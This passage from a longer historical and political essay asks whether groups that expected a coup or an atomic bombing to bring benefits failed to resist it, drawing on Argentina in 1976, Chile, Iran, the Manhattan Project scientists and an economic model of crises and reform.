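Seven left-wing organisations in Argentina had different expectations of what the 1976 coup would bring. They can be compared because they faced the same army on the same day and many of their publications survive, but their expectations were not randomly assigned, and they also differed in size and in whether they had weapons. Cernadas and Tarcus (2006), in *Las izquierdas argentinas y el golpe del 24 de marzo de 1976*, introduce a selection of texts from all seven. They chose only texts published between late 1974 and early 1977, and left out the groups' later accounts of themselves.

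Juan Perón, who had founded Argentina's largest political movement, returned from eighteen years of exile and became president again in October 1973. He died the following July, and his widow, Isabel, succeeded him. Lida, Crespo and Yankelevich (2007), in *Argentina, 1976. Estudios en torno al golpe de Estado*, describe how officials in her government organised and paid for paramilitary squads that attacked the Peronist left, while guerrillas stepped up attacks on civilian and military targets. They write that the traditional parties could do nothing in Congress to stop the crisis, and that Congress ended up relying on the armed forces.

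The unions had more power. In mid-1975 they called the first general strike against a Peronist government and forced out the economy minister and José López Rega, the president's most powerful adviser. But workers were demoralised afterwards, and employers' groups and major newspapers encouraged a coup. On 24 March 1976 a junta led by the army commander, Jorge Videla, took power with little opposition, although elections were due before the end of the year. No left-wing group alone could have prevented the coup, so q in the decision rule was low for each of them.

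### The Communist Party and the "moderate" generals

The Communist Party did not expect to gain from a coup. In September 1975 its weekly newspaper warned that reactionaries wanted a dictatorship like the one General Augusto Pinochet had set up in Chile. The issue dated 24 March 1976, which had gone to press the day before, said a coup would set the country back by years.

The party wanted a cabinet of civilians and officers drawn from a broad democratic coalition, and it thought the army could supply suitable officers. In 1975 its newspaper reported that some officers were studying capitalism critically and following the socialist countries with growing understanding. It also praised Videla for treating terrorism as a political, social and economic problem.

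The day after the coup, the party's central committee said a coup had not been the best method, but that it would judge the junta by its actions. It found that the junta's declared aims matched parts of the party's programme and welcomed the rejection of a "Pinochetist" solution. The committee wrote that the junta would be a step forward if it was a transition to the kind of government the country needed. This was a conditional expectation that the coup would hasten the outcome the party wanted. The party stated it only after the coup, so it can't explain why the party failed to prevent the coup.

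Argentina's Communist Party believed that Videla was holding back a more brutal faction, so opposing him might bring worse men to power. That belief may explain why the party promised to support the "democratic and progressive" aims he had announced in a speech. The same party statement reported that, by 25 September, more than 200 Communists were in prison and dozens had been kidnapped and were still missing. The disappearances were evidence that the supposed moderates were either unwilling or unable to stop the killing. The party therefore had good reason to revise its forecast, and after the coup it resisted less than its own goals required.

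Cernadas and Tarcus explain the policy differently, by the party's long habit of working within the law, its concern for Soviet interests and, perhaps above all, its wish to preserve its organisation. The junta suspended the Communist Party but dissolved several parties that were more radical, so caution may have given the Communists some protection. If preserving the organisation was the main motive, the theory about moderate generals was largely an excuse. The party repudiated the policy at its first congress after the dictatorship.

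### The parties that expected no benefit

The Revolutionary Communist Party (PCR), a Maoist group, called for resistance well before the coup. In a leaflet from about November 1974, it said people could still prevent a coup and should form armed self-defence brigades. It had little faith in Isabel Perón's reforms, but thought the struggle against the plotters could unite workers and lead to a revolutionary government. Trotsky had similarly concluded from Kornilov's defeat that revolutionaries could gain by resisting the danger.

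In the week of the coup, the PCR urged its supporters to defend the government alongside Peronist workers and demanded arms for the people. It thought the main plot came from pro-Soviet officers, so it was wrong about who was planning the coup, and it was also wrong about how many people would fight. Its small size is enough to explain its failure.

Defending the government also made it harder to find allies. In 1975 another Maoist party, Vanguardia Comunista, had expelled a regional leader partly for wanting to follow the PCR into what it called capitulation to the government. The party preferred to prepare a general strike that could support an armed uprising. Both parties wanted to stop a coup, but they disagreed about whether this meant protecting a president whose government was repressing the left.

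The two main Trotskyist parties made a different mistake. According to Cernadas and Tarcus, both played down the likelihood and importance of a coup. After the coup, they argued that Argentina was still in a pre-revolutionary or revolutionary period, and that its workers had not suffered the kind of defeat Pinochet had inflicted in Chile. In the decision rule's terms, they underestimated H, as the KPD had with Hitler.

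### The guerrillas

The People's Revolutionary Army (ERP), the armed wing of a Marxist party, had hoped for a democratic opening when López Rega fell. It soon concluded that Argentina was close to civil war. In December 1975 it attacked an army arsenal at Monte Chingolo, outside Buenos Aires, and lost badly.

After the coup, the ERP's leader, Mario Roberto Santucho, published an appeal titled "Argentines, to arms!" The ERP held that the coup had only exposed a conflict that already existed, much as Marx expected free trade to show workers their real enemy. Shortly before soldiers killed Santucho in July 1976, the leadership acknowledged that popular activity was declining but did not change the party's military plans. By early 1977 the party's armed activity had practically stopped.

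The Montoneros, the main Peronist guerrilla organisation, had helped to bring Perón back but broke with him in 1974. In August 1975 they demanded his widow's resignation, immediate elections and an end to repression. They wrote that if the government and the armed forces refused, the crisis would drag both to "their own destruction" and the people would intensify the revolutionary war. They said this would require much greater sacrifice, which they were willing to make.

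The Montoneros' leader, Mario Firmenich, is widely quoted as telling the novelist Gabriel García Márquez in 1977 that the group had known by late October 1975 that a coup was coming within the year. He reportedly said that they did nothing to prevent it, because it was part of the struggle inside Peronism, and that they prepared to lose 1,500 people in the first year, believing they would win sooner or later if they lost fewer. The interview circulates mostly in later retellings, so its wording and the number are less certain than what the organisation printed at the time. But the account fits the August 1975 statement, in which the Montoneros already expected a war with heavier losses and their enemies' collapse.

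This reasoning was more careful than Remmele's in one respect, since it included an estimate of the losses. But a forecast that the Montoneros would survive did not show that the coup would help them, because an organisation can survive a year of repression and still lose, especially if the people it hopes to lead are too frightened to follow.

The Montoneros explained how they hoped to benefit in an article in their magazine for April and May 1976, soon after the coup. They believed that Perón's death and his widow's failure had left Peronist workers without leaders, and that only the Montoneros could lead them. They planned to become a revolutionary party with its own army. They admitted that they were making this change on the defensive, while the enemy was trying to annihilate them.

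By the end of the year they were describing the coup as a shift in the balance of power in the enemy's favour. They acknowledged heavy losses among their leaders and members, and expected more military defeats. Despite a year of evidence against their forecast, they still predicted that the dictatorship's economic and political troubles would provoke a popular reaction, which would partly rebuild the forces the regime had destroyed.

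Some members of the Montoneros saw the danger, including the writer Rodolfo Walsh, who worked in their intelligence service. He wrote internal papers in late 1976 urging the leadership to retreat, arguing that frightened workers were falling back on the Peronism they knew rather than moving towards the guerrillas. His criticism shows that a member could make a better forecast at the time using what the organisation already knew.

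Walsh (1977) estimated in *Carta abierta de un escritor a la Junta Militar* that the regime had secretly killed between 1,500 and 3,000 people in its first year. He dated the letter on the first anniversary of the coup, and a navy squad shot him the next day. The letter also cited an underground press survey of 40 genuine clashes between 18 December 1976 and 3 February 1977 that killed 63 guerrillas and 23 members of the government's forces. At that rate, about 490 guerrillas would die in open combat in a year. Secret killings were therefore the larger danger, and a plan for surviving a war of ambushes and raids did not protect people from kidnapping.

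### What the guerrillas could have done earlier

Stopping their attacks may have been the most useful thing the guerrillas could have done before the coup. Cernadas and Tarcus argue that armed groups had shifted the conflict to terms that favored their enemies and helped the army regain legitimacy as a political force. The Montoneros' attack on a regiment in Formosa in October 1975 and the ERP's attack at Monte Chingolo raised tensions further. A truce would have weakened one argument for the coup, although the generals and their civilian allies had others.

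The Montoneros had reasons to reject a truce that were unrelated to what might follow a coup. Government-backed death squads were already murdering their members, and the Montonero leaders had declared war on Isabel Perón's government in 1974. They could easily have believed that a military government would be only somewhat worse, and that belief alone could explain why they did nothing to stop the coup.

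Caviasca argues in *The military question and argentinean guerrilla's organizations* that both guerrilla groups' strategies toward the armed forces failed. The ERP consistently confronted the military, while the Montoneros tried to influence nationalist officers or encourage a nationalist current among them. By March 1976 the armed opposition was already weak. If this is right, some of the Montoneros' inaction resulted from earlier defeats.

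After the coup, the Montoneros carried out attacks, organised sabotage, published underground newspapers and publicised the regime's torture abroad, which rules out laziness or indifference. In 1979 and 1980 their exiled leaders sent members back to Argentina for a "counter-offensive", and the regime killed many of them. Some historians connect this turn to insurrection with the revolutionary victory in Nicaragua in 1979, but Confino (2023), in *La insurrección de Montoneros (1979-1980). Entre la doctrina y la práctica*, thinks foreign examples mattered less.

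A group that believes a coup will start a war it can win has less reason to prevent the coup and more reason to fight afterwards. The Communist Party, by contrast, opposed a coup in print until the last day, then hoped the new rulers would be moderate, which gave it a reason not to fight them.

But the groups that fought hard did not necessarily resist well. Cernadas and Tarcus found that left-wing groups generally failed to give their members a defensive plan for a long period of brutal repression, even though they had seen what happened in Chile. They argue that a more realistic analysis could have helped these groups protect their members and oppose the dictatorship more effectively. False hope probably harmed the Montoneros as much after the coup as before it, because it kept members in a fight that the organisation was losing.

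The dictatorship lasted until 1983 and, according to Lida and colleagues, killed about 30,000 people in its camps. It gave way to an elected government after losing a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. The Montoneros played no leading part in that government, and none of the seven organisations got the revolution it had wanted.

### Chile's Christian Democrats

Chile's Christian Democrats were in a much stronger position than any group on the Argentine left. They were the country's largest party and, together with the right, controlled Congress under the Socialist president Salvador Allende. On 22 August 1973 their deputies helped pass, by 81 votes to 47, a resolution that accused the government of breaking the constitution and called on the military ministers to end the violations. The army overthrew Allende less than three weeks later.

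On 12 September the party's leadership, under Patricio Aylwin, blamed the coup on the disorder that Allende's government had caused. It said the armed forces had not sought power and that their traditions gave reason to trust that they would return power to the people. Chile had a long record of civilian government, so this expectation was more plausible than Remmele's forecast. Party leaders could also hope to do well in an early election.

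A day later, thirteen prominent Christian Democrats, including former interior minister Bernardo Leighton and Aylwin's brother Andrés, condemned the coup. Comparing them with Aylwin is better than comparing a guerrilla army with a legal party, because they belonged to his party and had access to much the same information. The comparison suggests that neither weakness nor ignorance forced the party's leaders to excuse the coup.

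However, it doesn't show that a different forecast about military rule caused the split. Several of the thirteen came from the wing of the party that was less hostile to Allende, and a person can condemn a coup on principle even if he expects military rule to be brief. Both statements also came after the coup, so they are better evidence of how each side responded to the new government than of what it would have done to save the old one.

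The Christian Democratic leaders could have worked harder for a settlement with Allende in the preceding months, or made clear to the officers that they would oppose a coup. Talks between the party and Allende had failed that summer, and his own coalition was divided over concessions. Many Christian Democrats also feared civil war or a left-wing dictatorship, and this fear is the best rival explanation for the leaders' conduct. If they thought a coup would prevent something worse, they had a reason to accept it whether or not they expected the generals to leave soon.

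General Pinochet stayed in power until March 1990. Gunmen shot and seriously wounded Leighton and his wife in Rome in 1975. Pinochet's government suspended the Christian Democratic Party, then dissolved it in 1977. The party later became one of the dictatorship's main opponents, led the campaign that defeated Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite, and provided the next president, Patricio Aylwin.

The leaders were therefore right only that civilian rule would eventually return. Chile had been due to elect a new president in 1976, so the coup delayed the next free presidential election by thirteen years, unless Allende's government would have ended elections, which many of the party's leaders feared.

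### Iran's Tudeh party

The Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet Communist party, actively supported a government that might destroy it. After the revolution of February 1979 overthrew the Shah, the party backed Ayatollah Khomeini, who wanted an Islamic republic under clerical supervision. The Tudeh's leaders gave more weight to Khomeini's break with the United States than to the obvious reasons Communists had to fear clerical rule. Soviet theorists held that an anti-imperialist government could move a country towards socialism even if its rulers were not socialists.

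The party endorsed the Islamic republic in the referendum of March 1979. It continued to support Khomeini as his followers drove liberals out of power and suppressed rival left-wing groups. This support helped to remove people who might later have been the party's allies, so it was closer to promoting the harmful development than to failing to resist it.

The Tudeh might have tried to build an alliance against clerical domination while liberals and other left-wing groups could still organise openly, but it is doubtful that this would have worked. Decades of repression had left the party small, Khomeini had enormous popular support, and Iraq's invasion in September 1980 made opposition look like disloyalty.

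In February 1983 the authorities began arresting the party's leaders. They broadcast confessions by several leaders, including the general secretary, Noureddin Kianouri, and banned the party in May. The government later executed some of its members, and many more died in the prison massacres of 1988.

This was disastrous for the Tudeh, but Iranian groups that opposed Khomeini did no better. The Fedaian, a Marxist guerrilla organisation, split in 1980 over whether to support the government, and the authorities eventually crushed both factions. The People's Mojahedin, who combined Islam with left-wing politics, took up arms in June 1981, and the government executed thousands of their members and supporters. By comparison, supporting Khomeini kept the Tudeh legal for about two more years.

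The party's loyalty to Moscow and its wish to remain legal could therefore explain much of its conduct, even if it did not believe that clerical rule would hasten socialism. If its leaders thought that supporting Khomeini would protect the party for long, they made a serious error. By 1981 they had seen him turn on former allies, so they had reason to expect the same treatment.

### Why remembered cases mislead

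Failed forecasts like these are easier to remember than successful ones. In 1913 Lenin wrote to the novelist Maxim Gorky that a war between Austria and Russia would be very useful to the revolution, though he thought it unlikely. The war began the next year and helped bring the Bolsheviks to power in 1917. Leaving out his case makes such forecasts seem less reliable than they are, though his success does not show that others were right to make similar ones.

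A writer can also find a link between expectation and inaction where there is none. Suppose that 100 parties face a coup and 20 of them expect to gain from it. If 10 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80 do little to prevent it, the expectation makes no difference, because half of each group fails to resist. But a writer who looks only for parties that expected to gain and did little will find 10 examples. He will miss the 10 that expected to gain and resisted anyway, and the 40 that did little for other reasons.

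Which cases get studied also depends on how they turned out. Few people study what an opposition party hoped to gain from a failed coup, but when a coup succeeds and the new rulers kill the party's leaders, historians search the party's newspapers for the mistake. Some of the most damaging descriptions of a party also come from its rivals. The PCR claimed in its 1974 leaflet that Montoneros leaders wanted a particular kind of coup because the people's chains would be golden, but a rival's claim is weak evidence of what those leaders thought.

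People usually cite Chile and Iran because party leaders there misjudged their future rulers, which makes these cases weaker evidence than Argentina. The Argentine comparison reduces this problem because Cernadas and Tarcus started from one coup and included groups with different expectations. The problem remains in part, since they left out several left-wing organisations and found nothing from Vanguardia Comunista after the coup. Every group also lost, so the comparison cannot show that a better forecast would have changed the result.

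| Group | What it expected | What it could have done | What it did | What followed | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine Communist Party | Harm from a coup; afterwards, progress through moderate generals | Help build a civilian alliance; withhold support from Videla | Opposed the coup, then backed a supposed moderate wing | Prison, kidnappings and murders, though the party survived | It wanted to protect its organisation and Soviet interests |
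| PCR | Harm from a coup; progress through fighting it | Call for a joint defence, with little power to organise one | Urged people to arm and defend the government | The coup succeeded with little opposition | It was too small to matter |
| ERP | A civil war that the coup would make plain to everyone | Suspend its attacks | Fought before and after the coup | Its armed activity had nearly ended by early 1977 | It was already committed to war |
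| Montoneros | A costly war and a chance to lead Peronist workers | Suspend attacks and seek allies | Reportedly did nothing to prevent the coup, then fought hard | Heavy losses, exile and no revolution | The government was already killing its members |
| Chilean Christian Democratic leaders | Brief military rule | Press for a settlement and warn officers against a coup | Helped to isolate Allende, then excused the coup | More than sixteen years of dictatorship | They feared Allende's government more |
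| Tudeh | Progress towards socialism through an anti-American government | Seek an alliance against clerical domination | Supported Khomeini, even against his left-wing opponents | Arrests, a ban and executions from 1983 | It followed Soviet policy and wanted to stay legal |

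## Atomic scientists who expected the bomb to bring international control

The Argentine parties differed in size and weapons as well as in what they expected from a coup, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the expectation. The scientists who built the atomic bomb are easier to compare because they worked on the same secret American programme, the Manhattan Project, and knew roughly the same things about the weapon. Many of them also wanted the postwar world to have an international authority strong enough to stop nations from making atomic bombs. In the summer of 1945 they disagreed about whether dropping the bomb on Japan would hasten its creation.

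### The case against a surprise attack

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed the main reason many of the scientists had for joining the bomb project. On 11 June, seven of them at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's Chicago branch, finished a report for the government. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the weapon. The scientists thought every nation had reason to want an agreement, so only mistrust could prevent one. They expected a surprise attack to create that mistrust, because few people would believe that a country that had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon really wanted to abolish it.

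The Franck Report proposed setting off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

Franck and his colleagues doubted that the United States should even hold a demonstration if an agreement was unlikely, because a race would then come anyway and each year of delay would lengthen the American lead. So they thought a surprise attack was a mistake whether or not international control was achievable. In terms of the decision rule, if control was possible, Δ was negative. If it was not, using the bomb added to the harm (H) by starting the race sooner. But quick use might also save American lives, which had to be weighed against both dangers. The seven did not estimate how many, and said only that the long-term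 losses "may" outweigh the lives saved.

One of the seven, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, also wrote a petition to President Truman that did not depend on a forecast about control. In his covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) said the petition rested on "purely moral considerations", and that one could make many arguments from expediency on either side. In the final version, dated 17 July, he wrote that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified unless the United States had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused them. About 68 scientists signed it, according to Burr (2005) in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Truman had already left for Europe and never saw it.

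### The scientists who thought use would help

Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the Franck Report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, on 12 June. In his covering note he warned that without a "military demonstration", by which he meant an attack, it might be impossible to persuade nations to make the sacrifices that lasting security required. He also thought that if a harmless demonstration failed, the war would last longer and more people would die.

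Stimson asked for the opinion of his Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory designing the bomb at Los Alamos. Four days later, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) described two groups among their fellow scientists. One wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken the American position in later negotiations. The other wanted to save American lives by using the bomb immediately. They believed this would also "improve the international prospects", because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel said it was closer to the second group.

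The panel also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and asking how they could cooperate, so it was not relying only on the shock of an attack to improve relations. The government did little of this. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Soviet intelligence had been following the project since 1941, according to OSTI, the US energy department's science information office, so Stalin learned mainly that Truman was not confiding in him.

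James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, sat on the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy. In September 1944 he and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, had warned Stimson that preventing a dangerous arms race would require international inspection. According to Malloy's *Four Days in May* (2009), Conant proposed on 31 May 1945 that the first target should be a vital war plant surrounded by workers' houses. The evidence that he linked the bomb's use to international control is later and second-hand. In a 1947 letter to the broadcaster Raymond Swing, Stimson wrote that Conant had said one of his main reasons for advising the bomb's use was that nothing else would awaken the world to the need to abolish war. By then Conant had urged Stimson to answer critics of the bombing, so he had a motive to remember a noble reason.

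Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist at Los Alamos, stated the expectation most clearly when he turned down Szilard's request for help with the petition in early July. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that there was no chance of outlawing any single weapon, and that if humanity had a slim chance of survival, it lay in getting rid of war. He thought people first had to learn the facts about the bomb, which might persuade them that they could not survive another war. "For this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing," he wrote. He acknowledged the harm, calling the bomb dreadful in the same letter.

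### The Chicago poll

Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that 150 people, about two-thirds of the academic staff he set out to poll, each chose one of five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a quick surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
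| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a military demonstration in Japan, is ambiguous. It could mean exploding the bomb over an empty area, or attacking one target and then waiting. Compton had used the phrase for an attack in his note to Stimson. The share of voters willing to start with an attack was 61% if most of them read it that way, but only 15% if they took it to mean a harmless explosion.

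People have therefore used the poll to support opposite conclusions. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, notes that 87% accepted military use in some form, while 72% chose to begin with a demonstration of some kind. Compton told Washington that his vote was with the majority and that the bomb should be used no more drastically than needed to bring surrender.

The date is also uncertain. Daniels wrote that everyone voted on Thursday 18 July, but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday, and the bookseller places the vote before the first atomic test on 16 July. The date matters a little because scientists who knew that the bomb worked might have answered differently. A larger problem is that Daniels did not ask for reasons, and none of the five options mentioned international control. The poll therefore can't show how many of those who favoured using the bomb expected its use to make another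 war less likely.

### Whether the expectation changed what anyone did

Teller's letter to Szilard is unusually direct evidence, though about only one man. He wrote that he would quit working on the bomb if he became convinced that the moral objections were valid, but that he would hardly start protesting. (The transcription in Wellerstein (2012), *Martian perspectives*, has "keep" rather than "quit", but "quit" fits Wellerstein's own reading of the passage.) If even a successful moral argument would not have made Teller protest, a better forecast of the effects of Hiroshima probably wouldn't have either.

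He also had several other reasons. He wrote that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that happening to invent it gave scientists no right to decide how to use it. He sent a copy to Oppenheimer, his director, with a note saying he believed they agreed on the main points. He may also have written the letter to stay on good terms with Oppenheimer.

In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), Teller wrote that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition. In his 1945 letter, he had mentioned no such conversation and had presented the decision as his own. In his memoirs, published in 2001, he wrote that he could no longer agree with the person who had written the letter, although he stood by its attack on secrecy. Wellerstein reports that Teller had come to think Szilard was right that scientists had a special responsibility, and Oppenheimer was right that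 they knew too little about politics. Teller also regretted that nobody had worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told Truman about it.

He gave little weight in these later explanations to the idea that combat use would teach people to abolish war. The idea may never have been very important to him. But by then he knew that people had not abolished war, and he had a reputation to protect, so what he chose to remember is weak evidence of his motives in 1945.

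Szilard, on the opposite side from Teller, objected to using the bomb on moral grounds, so he would have opposed it even if someone had proved that bombing Japan would lead to international control. People on either side of an argument can shape a forecast to fit their decision. A scientist horrified by the thought of burning a city had a motive to believe that burning it would also be bad diplomacy.

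Where a scientist worked mattered too. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, and the slower pace gave its staff time to talk about the postwar world, according to CERN Courier. Los Alamos was still racing to finish the bomb, and Richard Feynman, who worked there, later said that he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. A scientist who never thinks about whether to continue can fail to protest without having any theory about the bomb's consequences.

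Compton and Franck both worked at the Chicago laboratory and knew much the same facts, but they made opposite forecasts and gave opposite advice. However, Compton also advised Stimson, was responsible to Washington for the laboratory, and thought the bomb would save lives. Any of these, rather than his forecast, could account for his advice.

The scientists' lack of influence explains less than one might expect about why some of them did not oppose using the bomb. Malloy does find no evidence that anyone at the top of the government considered whether to use it, as opposed to how and where. According to the Nuclear Museum, Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", and Stimson may never have seen the report. But the scientists who felt shut out were the ones who protested, while the four members of the panel, whom Stimson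 had asked for advice, told him that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

The expectation was most likely to affect events through that advice. Stimson had moral doubts about bombing cities and might have listened if the panel had proposed a workable demonstration. But its members said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, which was reason enough not to propose one. Oppenheimer later admitted that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan. Their confidence about what would make Japan surrender may have done more damage than their hopes for the postwar world.

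The wish to impress the world also affected the choice of targets. In May 1945, a committee of officers and scientists meeting in Oppenheimer's office wanted the first use to be spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. That was a reason to prefer a large city to an isolated base. But Malloy shows that engineers had designed the bomb to destroy cities, and that by December 1944 the head of ordnance at Los Alamos thought the only open question was which city to bomb.

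### What became of international control

The bombing almost immediately made international control an urgent subject. In September 1945 Stimson urged Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about the bomb without waiting for Soviet society to become freer. He thought the right approach would inspire trust. The Franck committee had similarly held that control depended on trust, but Stimson reached his view after the two attacks.

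In March 1946, a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal produced a plan for international control of atomic energy. Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* names Oppenheimer as the plan's main drafter. The consultants saw little hope in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb. They wanted an international agency to take over the dangerous activities, from mining uranium to making fissionable material, and to leave the rest to national and private research. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* records that no nation would legally own atomic weapons, or the materials and plants for making them, once the plan was in full operation.

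Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing stocks first, then arranging controls. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy carried out two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

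The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck and his colleagues had estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Their estimate was close, but they had not allowed for spies, who gave Soviet scientists much of the design.

The hope that combat use would lead to international control therefore failed within about eighteen months. This doesn't show that the Franck committee was right about the effect of a surprise attack. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, which fits their warning, but he already had agents inside the American project and would have learned as much from a demonstration. He was also unlikely to let foreign inspectors into Soviet mines and factories under any circumstances. If an agreement was never within reach, Hiroshima did not change its chances, and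 Δ for control was close to zero. The committee thought mistrust was the only obstacle, and they seem to have underestimated how much of it existed before August 1945.

Partial controls came much later. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, barred most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, provided for inspections, and committed all parties to negotiate towards disarmament. Both treaties were achievements, and the inspections drew partly on ideas from 1946. But five countries kept their weapons under the second treaty, and by then the United States alone had roughly 30,000 warheads. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and radioactive fallout from hydrogen-bomb tests are also more immediate explanations for the treaties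 than the atomic bombing of Japan some two decades earlier.

### Whether Hiroshima helped to create a taboo

A stronger argument that the bombing did some good is that without it, a government might have first used the bomb in the Korean War or a crisis over Berlin, when the weapons were larger or both sides had them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that a moral taboo is part of the reason. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, people could learn what the bomb does from photographs, survivors and the number of dead, estimated at about 110,000 to 210,000 by the end of 1945.

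Truman's reaction supports this. On 10 August 1945 he ordered no further atomic attacks without his express permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to the diary of Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary. Truman later fought in Korea for two and a half years without using the bomb, even during months when his army was retreating.

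But the taboo was slow to appear. In 1955, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason why the United States shouldn't use small nuclear weapons against military targets as it would a bullet. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint between countries that both had the bomb, but it can't explain why nuclear powers accepted defeat by countries without it, as the United States did in Vietnam. The public may also be less opposed to using nuclear weapons than the theory assumes. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians, when the alternative was a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

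Other weapons give mixed evidence about whether people must suffer from a weapon before a taboo forms against it. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and a treaty banned its use in 1925. Italy broke the ban in Ethiopia ten years later. In 1972, governments agreed to ban even the possession of biological weapons, although no attack with them had shocked the world as Hiroshima had.

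To justify the attack on these grounds, one would also have to show that a demonstration could not have had enough of the same effect. It probably would have had less, since people learn little about burns and radiation sickness from a crater in a desert. But the argument could justify bombing one city at most. Under the order of 25 July, the air force was to deliver further bombs as soon as they were ready, and it is hard to see what people learned from the destruction of Nagasaki that they had not already learned from Hiroshima.

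If the taboo is real, it only partly vindicates the scientists who expected good to come of combat use. They had hoped for an end to war or an authority to control the bomb, and neither came about. The taboo also contradicts part of Teller's reasoning. He told Szilard that the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely nations would use it in any real conflict, whatever agreements they had made. If he had thought nations could build such a weapon and refrain from using it for decades, he would have had less reason to dismiss Szilard's attempt to restrain the use of the first one.

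## Whether crises and disasters bring the change people expect

Teller hoped that people would learn from a terrible event what they had not learned from argument. One bombing cannot show how often that happens, but researchers have studied what followed hundreds of financial crises, mass shootings and fallen dictatorships. Economists made the best theoretical case that harm can help while trying to explain why countries put off reforms that nearly everyone agrees they need.

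### How a crisis can end a stalemate

In *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* (1990; journal version 1993), Drazen and Grilli presented a model in which very high inflation can make people better off by giving rival groups a reason to settle the dispute that was blocking reform. Their model is based on one from *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1989), in which Alesina and Drazen asked why governments let debt and inflation grow for years when everyone can see that this has to stop.

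Suppose a shock cuts a government's revenue. Until politicians agree on new taxes, the government covers the gap partly by borrowing and partly by printing money, which causes inflation. Inflation hurts everyone, but it hurts some people more, such as the poor, who own fewer assets that keep their value. Ending inflation requires higher taxes, and two groups each want the other to pay most of them. Neither group knows how badly inflation is hurting the other.

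The result is a war of attrition, a model that biologists use for two animals fighting over a prize. Waiting is painful, but the other side may give in first. At the start, each group thinks its opponent might be the kind that gives in early. As time passes and nothing happens, each learns that its opponent is tougher than it had hoped, so the chance of a quick surrender falls. A group finally gives in when the expected gain from waiting a little longer has dropped to the cost of waiting:

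h(2α − 1) = γr(θ + ½ − α)

On the left, h is the chance per year that the other side gives in, and α (alpha) is the share of the new taxes that the losing side pays, so 2α − 1 is the gap between the loser's share and the winner's. On the right, r is the interest rate and γ (gamma) is the share of the deficit that the government covers through inflation or similar stopgaps. For each dollar raised that way, the group loses θ (theta) on top of its half of the dollar. The α on this side has a minus sign because waiting lets the group put off paying that share.

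A crisis increases θ or γ, which raises the right side of the equation, so a group gives in while there is still a fair chance that its opponent would have given in. The table uses invented figures to show how long the two groups would wait on average. The interest rate is 5%, the government covers half the deficit through inflation, and every value of θ in the range shown is equally likely.

| Situation | Extra loss per dollar (θ) | Loser's share of new taxes (α) | Average wait for reform |
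|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inflation | $0.50 to $1.50 | 70% | 9.0 years |
| Crisis | $1.00 to $2.00 | 70% | 5.6 years |
| Ordinary inflation, more equal taxes | $0.50 to $1.50 | 60% | 4.0 years |
| Ordinary inflation, less equal taxes | $0.50 to $1.50 | 80% | 15.4 years |

The crisis brings reform more than three years sooner, but sharing the taxes more equally brings it five years sooner without a crisis. If each side paid half, neither would have a reason to wait. People who want a reform badly enough to welcome a crisis could therefore first offer their opponents better terms.

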